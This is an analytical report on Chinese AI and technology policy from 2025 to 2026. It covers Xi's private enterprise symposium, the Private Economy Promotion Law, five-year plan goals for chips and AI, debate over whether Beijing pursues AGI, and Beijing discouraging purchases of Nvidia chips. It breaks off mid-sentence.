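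Thirty-one entrepreneurs took part, according to RIETI, a research institute linked to Japan's economy ministry. Five of the six speakers led "hard tech" companies, which make physical products such as chips, batteries and robots. Five guests were born after 1980, and Wang Xingxing was the only one born in the 1990s. Six of the companies were based in Zhejiang province, five of them in Hangzhou, the home of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Unitree. RIETI connected the inclusion of food producers and a cybersecurity firm with Beijing's concern for national security. It found no property developers on the list, although property had been one of the largest private industries before its deep recession.

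Jack Ma attracted the most attention because he had kept a low profile since regulators halted Ant's listing in 2020. In *Xi convenes private enterprise symposium; Wang Yi in Munich; Taiwan*, Bishop (2025) took Ma's front-row seat and handshake with Xi as clear signs of rehabilitation. The seat is better evidence than the handshake, since state television showed Xi shaking hands with all the entrepreneurs.

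Bishop also reported that the chief executives of Baidu and the online retailer JD.com had not been invited, and called this bad news for both companies. Other absences are harder to establish because the graphic of 14 names published by a social media account of the state broadcaster was labelled a partial list. It omitted the founders of the delivery company Meituan and the satellite company GalaxySpace, who both attended. Absence from the symposium did not mean exclusion from policymaking, since Baidu had a seat on the AI standards committee that the industry ministry had set up a few weeks earlier.

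### What Xi promised and demanded

The full readout appeared later the same day, and Bishop translated it in Sinocism's *Xi Jinping emphasized at the private enterprise symposium*. In the readout, Xi said that the Party's basic policies on the private economy "cannot and will not change" and described private companies' difficulties as local, temporary and solvable.

Xi's practical promises concerned everyday business problems. Officials were to remove barriers to fair competition, open more infrastructure projects to private bidders and make it easier and cheaper for private companies to borrow. They were also to settle overdue payments to private companies and stop arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures of property. Xi named no sum, deadline or responsible ministry for any of these measures.

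The passage on companies' duties to the country is somewhat longer than the passage on what officials will do for them. Xi told entrepreneurs to cultivate a sense of national duty, stick to their core businesses, innovate and help to develop the countryside. He also wanted them to supervise shareholders' conduct, prepare successors, treat workers well, protect the environment and give to charity. He had promised to curb abusive enforcement, but he added that any company that broke the law would be investigated, whatever its ownership.

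Apart from the names of the companies, the readout does not mention AI, chips or the United States. It reads like an account of a meeting about credit, unpaid bills and inspectors. The evidence that Xi was thinking about technological rivalry is mostly the guest list, which officials carefully drew up.

On the day of the symposium, the Supreme People's Court published six model cases, which lower courts use as guidance, on protecting companies' reputations. That afternoon, the legislature's leaders scheduled a second reading of a law on the private economy for the following week. Officials had evidently coordinated the symposium with other measures, although the legislature had been working on the law for more than a year.

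### The symposiums of 2018 and 2020

Xi had held two similar meetings before. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* left out the one in 2020, probably because that meeting also included state-owned and foreign companies.

| | 1 November 2018 | 21 July 2020 | 17 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic setting | Trade tension with the United States; public arguments that the private sector should give way to the state | Downturn caused by COVID-19 | Weak consumption and property market; new American tariffs |
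| Who spoke | Ten private entrepreneurs; technology had a smaller share of the guests than in 2025 | Seven people from private, state-owned and foreign companies and the self-employed | Six private entrepreneurs, five from hard tech and one from farming |
| Main promises | Tax cuts, easier credit, fair competition, protection of entrepreneurs' persons and property | Help for businesses to survive the pandemic | Fair competition, easier credit, payment of overdue bills, fewer arbitrary fines and seizures |
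| What followed | Tax cuts and more credit for small companies in 2019 | Relief on rent, social insurance and loans; regulators halted Ant's listing within four months | An enforcement campaign and a new law in spring 2025 |

Xi focused most on reassuring entrepreneurs at the 2018 meeting. He called them "our own people" and cited figures showing how much the Party depended on them. Private companies accounted for more than half of tax revenue, 60 per cent of output, 70 per cent of technological innovation and 80 per cent of urban jobs. Guangdong, Jiangsu and other provinces soon held their own symposiums.

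Xi's record on these promises is uneven. The government cut value-added tax in 2019, as Xi had said it would. It was much less successful with promises that required officials to restrain themselves. In 2018 Xi told large companies and government departments to stop delaying payments to private suppliers, and the state then tried to clear the debts. More than six years later he had to make the same promise again. He also raised the problems of expensive loans and unfair competition again, even though the State Council had issued 31 measures to help private companies in July 2023. Bishop wrote that the 2025 meeting "should not be needed at all".

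The promises made at the 2020 meeting were about helping businesses survive the pandemic, and the government did provide relief. Xi also used the meeting to explain "dual circulation", a strategy of relying more on the home market while staying connected to foreign ones. The crackdown that began that autumn broke the general assurance of support, but no specific promise about rent or loans.

In 2020, Xi had held up several patriotic entrepreneurs of the past as models. Bishop pointed out that some of these men ended up "donating" their assets to the country and that at least one killed himself. Bishop considered it good news that Xi named none of them in 2025.

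### Three readings of the meeting

Many analysts saw the symposium as the end of the crackdown on technology companies. According to *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025), they called it a "symbolic" end because officials had stopped their regulatory campaign years earlier. In July 2023, when Premier Li Qiang met executives from Alibaba, the video app Douyin and the social platform Xiaohongshu, *China Premier met major platform companies, vows more support* (Li, 2023) had already reported that the crackdown was ending. If the symposium did mark the end of the crackdown, companies that regulators had punished should regain normal access to officials and markets, and consumer internet companies should benefit as much as chipmakers.

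Others saw the symposium as an effort to mobilise companies for technological rivalry with the United States. RIETI concluded from the guest list that Beijing wanted private companies to lead innovation in chips, AI, energy and robotics. Bishop thought Chinese leaders needed to "harness and encourage" the best private companies to revive the economy and get past foreign technology restrictions. Larry Hu, an economist at the investment bank Macquarie, told clients that Beijing was becoming more pro-business as a second trade war approached. If this view is right, the state would favour companies with useful technology when giving out money and invitations, and officials would expect something in return.

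The symposium can also be read as a reminder of Party authority. Xi told entrepreneurs to align their thinking with the Party leadership's view of the economy, and Wang Huning closed the meeting by telling everyone to study Xi's speech. Bishop attributed Ma's return partly to his conduct. Ma, a Party member, had kept quiet and not complained in public about his treatment. Xu Ming of GalaxySpace, a guest, told Yicai afterwards that his company was "more determined to pursue technological innovation and self-reliance", which is close to the official wording. If this reading is right, favour will depend on behaviour, and the Party will restrict even its most valuable companies when they want to do something it opposes.

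Much of what happened later fits more than one of these readings. A state investment in a chip company, for example, could show goodwill, a technological priority or a wish for control. Cases where the readings predict different outcomes are more useful. How officials treat a successful company with no strategic technology can distinguish the end of the crackdown from mobilisation. How they treat an AI developer that wants to move people, shares or technology abroad can show whether a company's importance protects it from the Party or gives the Party more reason to control it.

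### Share prices

Investors were optimistic in early 2025, but the available figures cannot show how much the symposium contributed. By 18 February the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large Chinese technology companies listed in Hong Kong, had risen 28 per cent since the start of the year, according to Gordon. Xiaomi and BYD had gained more than 40 per cent, Alibaba more than 55 per cent and the chipmaker SMIC more than 60 per cent.

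These gains cover seven weeks, which also include the release of R1 and the excitement about Chinese AI that followed. Financial researchers usually try to isolate an event's effect by taking a company's return over a few days and subtracting the return expected from the movement of the whole market. Even with that method, the effect would be hard to measure here, because investors were already discussing whether Ma would attend before the meeting, and some of the effect may have reached share prices early.

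The differences between companies are also weak evidence of what an invitation was worth. Alibaba beat the index by about 27 percentage points, and Ma was in the front row. But SMIC, which is not named among the published guests, beat it by more than 32. Investors may have been buying companies that stood to gain from AI and self-sufficiency, whether or not Xi had invited their founders.

Chinese technology shares had also rallied after the premier's meeting in July 2023, but doubts about Beijing's intentions remained. Rising share prices reflect what investors expect officials to do, and those expectations had been wrong before.

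### The Private Economy Promotion Law

Bishop wrote after the symposium that he was still waiting for more substantive policies. The most important was the Private Economy Promotion Law, China's first basic law devoted to the private economy. The legislature's standing committee had put it on its agenda in December 2023 and given it a first reading a year later. Bishop expected the full legislature to pass it in March 2025, but the standing committee passed it on 30 April, and it took effect on 20 May.

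The law gives private companies the same legal status, market opportunities and rights to develop as other companies. They may enter any industry not on a national list of restricted sectors, and they have an equal right to use capital, land, data and other inputs. The law bans arbitrary fees and fines and restricts the seizure of property. It also forbids officials to use administrative or criminal powers to interfere unlawfully in commercial disputes, a tactic some local governments had used to help favoured companies or collect money. Technology companies also benefit from the state's undertaking to support capable private firms in leading major national research projects.

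Critics have mainly doubted whether companies can enforce these rights. In many of the law's articles, the state "supports" or "encourages" something, and a court cannot easily decide whether an official has encouraged a company enough. When local officials break the rules, the usual remedy is for higher officials to order a correction and discipline those responsible. A company with a complaint therefore often depends on the same hierarchy that treated it badly. The law also places efforts to promote the private economy under the Party's leadership.

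The law protects companies best against local abuse, but the largest technology companies suffered most from decisions made in Beijing during the crackdown of 2020 to 2022. The law would have strengthened a company's case against a city that froze its accounts to collect a dubious fine. It would probably not have saved the tutoring companies, because the central government changed the rules for their entire industry. It also gives little help to a founder who receives informal guidance.

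Xi's promise to control inspectors and fines led to further action within ten weeks. Yicai's *China to Step Up Proactive Economic Policies, Premier Says* (2025) reports that the State Council issued directives on overdue payments and unfair fees in early 2025. Xinhua reported that on 25 April the Politburo ordered a special campaign to regulate how officials enforce the law against companies. These measures show that the symposium had some influence on the bureaucracy, or at least that leaders kept the subject on its agenda, but not how many fines officials cancelled or how much money companies recovered.

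At the same meeting the Politburo called for faster work on AI+ and for a "technology board" in the bond market to help innovative companies borrow. Xi had promised easier credit to private companies in general, but the new bond channel was for technology companies. This fits a reading of the symposium as mobilisation better than a reading of it as a broad truce with private business.

### The premier's later guests

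Premier Li continued to meet regularly with experts and entrepreneurs to discuss the annual work report or the economy. Developers of AI models attended only some of these meetings, but two more start-up founders took part in 2026.

| Date | AI or robotics entrepreneur | The company at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Robin Li, Baidu | Large internet company with its own models |
| 20 January 2025 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Released R1 the same day |
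| 9 April 2025 | Peng Zhihui, AgiBot | Robot maker; no model developer among the named guests |
| 19 January 2026 | Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Had listed in Hong Kong ten days earlier |
| 10 April 2026 | Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | Had recently raised at least $700 million |

Yan was one of nine speakers in January 2026. The others included the chairman of the state electricity company, the president of Peking University, a choreographer and a badminton champion. Zhang, in *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan at Symposium*, called Yan only the second AI entrepreneur to attend such a meeting, after Liang. This is correct only if Baidu is too broad a business to qualify as an AI company, since Robin Li would otherwise count too. The invitation was still notable because the guests also commented on the draft five-year plan for 2026 to 2030.

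MiniMax was an unusual choice because it depended on foreign customers. It earned more than 70 per cent of its revenue abroad and had only 385 employees, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier*. Officials were evidently willing to honour such a company, at least when it was already a success. Its stock market value was about $15.4 billion by the time Yan met the premier.

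Three months later, Yang attended a meeting on the economy with a brokerage's chief economist, a finance professor and the chairman of a port company. At the meeting, Li called for faster adoption of AI in manufacturing, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Premier Li Qiang urges faster adoption of industrial AI*. Trivium China's *Li Qiang invites Moonshot AI to econ symposium* (2026) reported that senior leaders had by then met almost every major Chinese developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built.

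Li held another meeting on 13 July 2026 and asked for large-scale commercial use of AI and other new technologies. Xinhua's English-language report, *China's premier chairs symposium on economic situation involving experts, entrepreneurs* (2026), named none of the guests. At these meetings, Li was interested in AI mainly as a way to make factories more productive and create new sources of growth. The official summaries include little about what the founders wanted from him.

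It is hard to tell whether meeting a leader helps a company. MiniMax listed before Yan met the premier, so the meeting cannot have caused the listing. Moonshot's case looks more suggestive. Yicai (2026) reported that, a month after Yang met Li, the company's new shareholders included China Mobile, a state telecommunications company, and a Beijing government AI fund. By September Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong, according to Caixin Global (2026).

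However, Moonshot already had strong models before the meeting. Alibaba and Tencent had invested in it, and it was raising money at a valuation of up to $12 billion. Its technical success could explain both Yang's invitation and the investment. A fair comparison would need a similar developer whose founder had not met a leader, and few were left by April 2026. For the same reason, it is hard to show that invited companies later gained subsidies or lighter regulation because of the invitation.

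### How the readings held up

Companies that had suffered in the crackdown regained access to officials. On 8 April 2025 the state planner invited Didi and four other private companies to discuss American tariffs, exports and jobs. Less than four years earlier, regulators had ordered Didi's app out of Chinese app stores. JD.com's chief economist joined the premier's meeting the next day, seven weeks after Bishop took its chief executive's absence from the symposium as bad news. These invitations support the view that the crackdown was over, and neither company owed its invitation to frontier technology.

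They are also a reason not to read too much into one guest list. Leaders invite different people to discuss different subjects. A chief economist may be invited to discuss the economy for reasons that have little to do with his employer's standing, and an exporter or large employer becomes more useful when tariffs rise. An absence in February could reflect disfavour, the limited number of seats or the topic.

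The end of the crackdown is a less convincing explanation of how the state treated AI companies. A mere relaxation should have given developers more freedom over their ownership, staff and foreign business, but in the first half of 2026 the state bought into leading developers, restricted some employees' travel and blocked deals. Those measures went beyond anything in the February 2025 readout, which warned companies only about breaking the law.

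Mobilisation explains much more of this record. The premier invited successive makers of leading models, and AI became a more explicit part of the official message. Xi did not mention AI in the 2025 readout, but in July 2026 he gave the keynote speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, the subject of DigiChina's forum. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that state investors brought AI companies access to computing power, data and industrial partners as well as money, and that such investments had strategic value for self-sufficiency.

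A state that only wanted faster technological progress would have had reasons to let researchers travel and companies make deals abroad, since both can bring in knowledge and capital. The restrictions of 2026 make more sense if leaders feared losing control of people and technology they had come to regard as national assets. The interpretation based on Party authority is hard to disprove, because its supporters can treat an invitation as a reward and a restriction as discipline. But it did imply one prediction that could have turned out false, that a company's value to the country would not protect it from intervention, and this came true for AI developers within about a year.

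## April 2025 to March 2026: what Beijing's plans ask of AI

On 25 April 2025, the day it ordered a campaign against abusive inspections and fines, the Politburo also held a study session on AI, its second on the subject after one in October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a lecture, the members discussed it, and Xi made a speech. The readout of the February symposium had not mentioned AI or chips, but at the study session Xi was much more specific about what China lacked.

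### What Xi told the Politburo

Xi told officials to "face disparities head-on" in AI, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and named "high-end microchips and foundational software" as core technologies that China had yet to master.

Foundational software, such as operating systems and compilers, sits between a chip and the programs that run on it. Developers have written most of the world's AI code for Nvidia's software, so a Chinese chip that was just as fast would still be harder to use. This helps explain why Xi asked for hardware and software that work together in one "autonomously controllable" system. The editor of DigiChina's forum on the session explains that phrase as independence from problematic foreign suppliers or interference. By that standard,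 a slow Chinese chip can be a better choice than a fast American one that Washington could withhold. Sinocism took Xi's request as more bad news for Nvidia in China.

Xi wanted companies to lead the work, together with universities, research institutes and users. He listed the support the state could offer, including tax policy, government purchasing, finance and AI education at every level, but named no sums. He also called the risks of AI "unprecedented" and asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, told DigiChina that such readouts usually include a sentence or two on safety. This one had a whole paragraph, though Xi didn't describe any particular danger.

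Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The readout, which came three months after R1 made DeepSeek famous, did not mention language models, reasoning models or agents. Paul Triolo saw more urgency in it. He thought Chinese leaders regarded falling behind in AI as close to an existential threat, and that Xi was responding directly to American chip controls.

### What AI+ counts as adoption

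Four months later the State Council published the AI+ opinions, which cover the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. Journalists have sometimes misread the opinions' adoption targets of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. For example, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described the goal as integrating AI "across 90% of the economy by 2030".

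The targets are much narrower, covering "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The State Council's list of devices includes connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, smart home appliances and wearables. A factory manager's AI-powered phone could therefore help meet the targets even if the production line ran exactly as before.

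The State Council gave no formula for the rate. It could be a share of products sold, devices in use, households or companies, and these would give very different results. A city might have 1 million phones, none with AI features, and its residents might replace 300,000 of them in a year. If 270,000 of the new phones have AI features, the adoption rate is 90 per cent of sales but 27 per cent of phones in use. Neither figure measures whether anyone uses the features. Officials reporting progress will have some freedom to choose the measure that makes it look better.

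Other parts of the programme are easier to check. A follow-up document, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), sets a goal of selecting 1,000 model companies for others to copy. The number selected will be easy to count, but being selected may raise a company's profile more than its productivity.

AI+ also deals with the supply of AI. The State Council promised support for chips, very large computing clusters and more efficient ways to train and run models. It encouraged universities to count contributions to open-source projects towards students' credits and staff evaluations. It also promised better rules for state investors on assessing risk, sharing losses and selling stakes, and more "patient capital", meaning money that can wait years for a return. Without such rules, the manager of a state fund may avoid a risky start-up because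 a loss could look like negligence or corruption.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

On 23 October 2025, the Party's Central Committee adopted its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) described "fierce international competition" in which China had to "seize the strategic initiative". The legislature passed the much longer final text on 12 March 2026, and the government published it the next day.

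Beijing's promise of "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing drew the most attention. In *Beijing vows “extraordinary measures” for tech self-sufficiency* (2025), Trivium China expected a much more aggressive effort to replace foreign technology but could not tell what the measures would be. *The Trivium Weekly Recap* said Beijing sees the next five years as a "make-or-break window" for technological independence.

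The final text gives a partial answer. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the phrase becomes "unconventional measures" to drive "decisive breakthroughs". The plan's methods include open competitions for research projects, prizes, and subsidies that the state pays only after a team has produced results. These could avoid some of the Big Fund's problems because the state would no longer have to pick a winner in advance. But they are hardly extraordinary, since Shenzhen already pays its computing vouchers after the work is done.

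#### Chips without a percentage

The plan sets no target for the share of chips that China should make at home. It lists areas to improve: older and advanced manufacturing processes, equipment, materials, high-performance processors and high-density memory. A separate box on frontier science adds AI chips and the software to run them. Triolo wrote in DigiChina's forum on the plan that Beijing was no longer thinking only about catching up in one generation of manufacturing, but also wanted to strengthen everything around the chip, including software, data and computing centres.

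None of the plan's 20 main indicators measures chips or AI. The closest are research spending, which should grow by more than 7 per cent a year after inflation, and the core digital industries, which should rise from 10.5 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. Growth of 7 per cent a year would raise research spending by about 40 per cent over five years, but it would be slower than the 9.1 per cent that the plan gives for 2025. Both indicators are "anticipatory", meaning the government expects to reach them but does not bind officials to do so.

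Leaving out a percentage may be sensible, because estimates of self-sufficiency depend heavily on whether analysts count foreign-owned plants, and a high overall share could hide a continuing shortage of the processors that AI developers need. It also means that there will be no percentage target against which to judge China's chip self-sufficiency in 2030.

#### Getting more from the compute China has

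The plan calls for more national computing hubs, but only for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters. It gives at least as much weight to using existing chips better. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues that American export controls led to this emphasis. In her view, more pressure from the state can do little to speed up chip engineering, whereas officials can directly reduce waste in data centres.

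Schaefer describes three ways of doing this. A national network would send work to data centres with spare capacity. Beijing would take more control over where local governments build new data centres, after many built them without enough demand or power. Companies and agencies would move from their own small server rooms to large cloud providers such as Alibaba and Huawei. By one official think tank's measure, about 28 per cent of Chinese organisations' computing capacity is in use in the cloud, which Schaefer compares with roughly 60 per cent in the United States.

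The gains could be large. If a data centre's chips are busy 30 per cent of the time and a scheduler raises that to 60 per cent, the centre does twice as much work with the same chips. But developers usually train frontier models on thousands of chips in one place, connected by very fast links, so spare capacity scattered across a dozen cities would be more useful for inference and for smaller models.

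For models themselves, the planners want better architectures, cheaper training and inference, and close coordination between makers of models, chips, cloud services and applications. The science minister, Yin Hejun, had named "new model algorithms and high-end AI chips" as priorities in October 2025, according to China's State Council. The planners also encourage work on agents, robots and "multimodal" models, which handle images and sound as well as text. The same passage mentions "exploring pathways towards general AI", a phrase analysts have argued about a great deal.

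#### More freedom inside state projects

A separate chapter covers innovation by private and state companies. The government promises to give them more say in national decisions about technology and more places in state research programmes. Leading companies that run state research projects would have more freedom to choose the technical approach and their partners, and to decide how to divide the money. Beijing also plans larger tax deductions for research and a section of the bond market for technology companies. The Politburo had called for the bond market section in April 2025.

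Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, reads this chapter as an admission of failure. Much of China's best research happens in state universities and institutes, while companies know what customers would buy. The previous plan had already called for companies to become the main force in innovation, and Murphy thinks leaders gave the idea a whole chapter because the mismatch had worsened. He also points out gaps. For example, the plan promises companies more scientific data from state projects but doesn't explain who will decide which companies get it.

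Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale School of Management, thinks incentives matter more than instructions. The finance ministry had proposed a 20 per cent price discount for domestic products when government buyers compare bids. A domestic product priced below 125 yuan would then beat a foreign one priced at 100. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. Sun notes that the developer Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the plan was final, because public customers already in effect required it. He worries that the subsidies may favour technology that turns out to be poor.

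The freedom applies only to how a company carries out a project that serves national goals. The government also promises in the plan stronger registration of algorithms, more security assessments and closer regulation of platform companies' data and algorithms.

#### What changed from the previous plan

| | Plan for 2021 to 2025 | Plan for 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Written before ChatGPT and the American chip controls of 2022 | Written after both |
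| Mentions of AI | 6 | 52 |
| Role of AI | One priority technology among several | A national programme that reaches most of the economy and government |
| Chips | Part of a general upgrade of industry | "Decisive breakthroughs" along the whole supply chain |
| Companies in research | A single call to strengthen their role | A full chapter |

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who counted the mentions, concluded that AI had moved from a minor to a central part of the government's ambitions. Some of the increase in mentions reflects the popularity of AI after 2022, and a document that attaches "AI+" to six fields will repeat the term often. The chapter on companies and the attention to compute are better evidence of a change in policy.

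Pei (2025), in *Same Strategy, But Different Emphasis*, found the Party's proposals "substantively similar" to those for the previous plan. The Party had adopted a development strategy centred on security in October 2020, two years before the broad American chip controls, and was continuing it with a gloomier view of the outside world. Other researchers noticed more confidence. The researcher Meicen Sun said in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) that five years earlier, Chinese science officials had mainly been afraid of falling too far behind the United States. The two observations are compatible, because officials can be more confident in China's abilities and also more worried that other governments will try to restrict them.

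### Xi's remarks in January and February 2026

While officials were finishing the plan, Xi spoke publicly about technology at least twice. On 20 January 2026 he told senior officials at the Central Party School that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it with the industrial revolution and the early internet. He asked for a "whole-of-nation" effort to remove bottlenecks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026).

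In the same speech Xi warned provinces that they "must not blindly or recklessly rush in all at once". He said they should fit new technology to local conditions and use it to improve existing industries. Many local officials had already built data centres that stood partly idle, so the warning probably mattered as much to them as the praise.

On 9 February Xi visited a national information technology innovation park in Beijing, where he looked at new products and talked with researchers and heads of technology companies. He called self-reliance in science and technology the "key" to making China a great modern socialist country, Xinhua (2026) reported, and told officials to pool the best resources and work faster on weaknesses. Xinhua named none of the executives, so it is hard to judge from the visit which companies were in favour.

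### Does Beijing want general intelligence?

Several American companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. Many analysts think China's leaders instead want to spread useful AI through the economy. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, told DigiChina after the April 2025 session that Beijing believed it could win the competition through adoption. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the idea of a shared race misleading. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* found that the final five-year plan prioritized broad use of AI.

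Others think this view underestimates Beijing. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the most detailed case, arguing that the Party pursues adoption and AGI together because each supports the other.

#### The wording of the plans

Both sides rely on the five-year plan's phrase about "general AI". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI or merely AI with many uses. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, told DigiChina that it literally means "general-purpose AI". She also noted that the government's 2026 work report left the subject out, which suggests that leaders see it as a distant goal.

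Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, replies that the planners mention general-purpose large models separately in the next sentence, which they would have had no reason to do if the first term meant the same thing. This is persuasive about what the words mean, but it doesn't show that AGI is urgent. Qian agrees that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI is near and decisive.

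The 2017 AI plan had already included theories of general AI among its research topics. In April 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo stressed the development of AGI, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between an imaginary believer and a sceptic. Two years later, the readout of the study session did not use the term.

Toner thought Zheng Nanning, an expert in computer vision, was an odd choice of lecturer for leaders interested in AGI. But Qian points out that Zheng has his own idea of AGI as a machine that senses its physical and social surroundings, acts on them and adjusts to what it finds. It isn't clear from the readout whether Zheng described this idea to the Politburo.

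#### Laboratories and local programmes

The Jamestown Foundation's strongest evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. In 2023 the city government promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes similar efforts in Wuhan, where researchers expect exposing AI to real problems will help them reach general AI.

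Some of these programmes look like ordinary local development. In 2023 Anhui province co-hosted a "general AI" competition that attracted more than 300 teams, and the province offered subsidies to winners who set up their projects there. Local officials have good reasons to give such an event a fashionable label. The institute in Beijing is harder to dismiss as local development because national ministries backed it and its research is explicitly about human-like general intelligence.

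The State Council's AI+ targets are for phones, cars, other devices and agents. China could meet them with models no more capable than those of 2025, so the Jamestown Foundation goes too far when it treats AI+ as a programme for "applied AGI".

#### Money

Sceptics compare Beijing's spending on AI with that of American technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of spending on AI for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that Beijing spent only about $300 million on an earlier AI "megaproject", divided among dozens of small research projects.

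The gap is real, but the first figure is what four private companies planned to spend in a year, and the second is for a government research programme from before ChatGPT. Washington has no comparable state project to build AGI either. Chinese companies also have less money and cannot freely buy the best chips, so low spending does not prove low ambition. The budgets do weigh against the claim that Beijing has been running a secret crash programme on the scale of the American companies' efforts. Such a programme would be difficult to hide because it would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of power.

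#### What companies say

Developers have been more open about AGI than officials have. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it a certainty in 2025 and named superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as the ultimate goal. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a leaked transcript of a closed meeting in May 2026, in which DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors that he was devoted to building AGI. Chorzempa told Thompson that Moonshot had the same goal and that other Chinese developers discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, on investor calls. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

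Founders may talk this way to attract money and staff, and their companies' goals may differ from the state's. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei has argued that China should use AI to solve practical problems, though Huawei sells equipment to the industries that would do so.

What companies build is better evidence of their aims than their slogans are. MiniMax, which other Chinese developers regard as purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and presented the work in the language of AI+. Qian concludes that analysts who search official texts for "AGI" will miss research that an American laboratory would describe as a step towards it.

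#### Adoption as a route to AGI

Qian also found that many leading Chinese scientists expect general intelligence to come from contact with the physical world. On this theory, a model first learns from text, images and sound. It then learns to predict the results of its actions, carries them out through a robot, and trains on what happens. Factory robots would supply data that text does not contain, so subsidising them would serve both industrial policy and AGI research.

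Qian acknowledges that the theory is convenient for a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. Following it may also be slow. American laboratories expect to make faster progress by having AI write code and run experiments, which requires compute that Chinese companies lack.

The documents up to March 2026 suggest that Beijing ranked adoption above general AI rather than choosing one over the other. Adoption had numerical targets and deadlines, and was part of nearly every ministry's work. General AI had research institutes and a phrase in the plan, but no deadline or published budget. The private developers Beijing was relying on had more ambitious goals than its plans did, and the plans contained no instruction to stop pursuing them.

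Leaders' views may also be changing. VandeHei wrote in September 2026 that China's leaders do not worry much about rogue AI that could end humanity. Two months later, an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own and threaten human survival. As jacquesthibs notes, the article did not call for slower development, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion.

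## July 2025 to August 2026: Beijing discourages purchases of Nvidia chips

In April 2025, Xi asked the Politburo for an "autonomously controllable" AI system. The same month, Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the United States banned the H800. The H20 calculates much more slowly than Nvidia's best chips, but its large, fast memory makes it good at inference.

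In July Nvidia announced that the US government had reversed course and would grant the licences. In August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials spent most of the next year discouraging Nvidia's Chinese customers from buying, even though Beijing had complained about American chip controls for years.

### The H20

On 15 July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that some Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting.

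The internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, meaning hidden functions that would give an outsider access or control. According to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed ways to shut down the chip remotely and track its users' locations. Nvidia denied this, and the regulator published no technical evidence. Members of Congress had proposed that spring to require location tracking in exported AI chips, which gave the worry some basis.

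Officials then questioned Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and other companies about why they wanted American processors. By around August Beijing had in effect blocked the H20, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. That week the market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law after buying the networking company Mellanox in 2020.

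Nvidia's reported H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

### The H200 reaches customs

Trump met Xi in South Korea at the end of October 2025. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if it paid the US government a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20. Reuters reported that Chinese technology companies soon ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, although Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. The orders were worth about $54 billion.

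The US rule took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences, but would now judge each application separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

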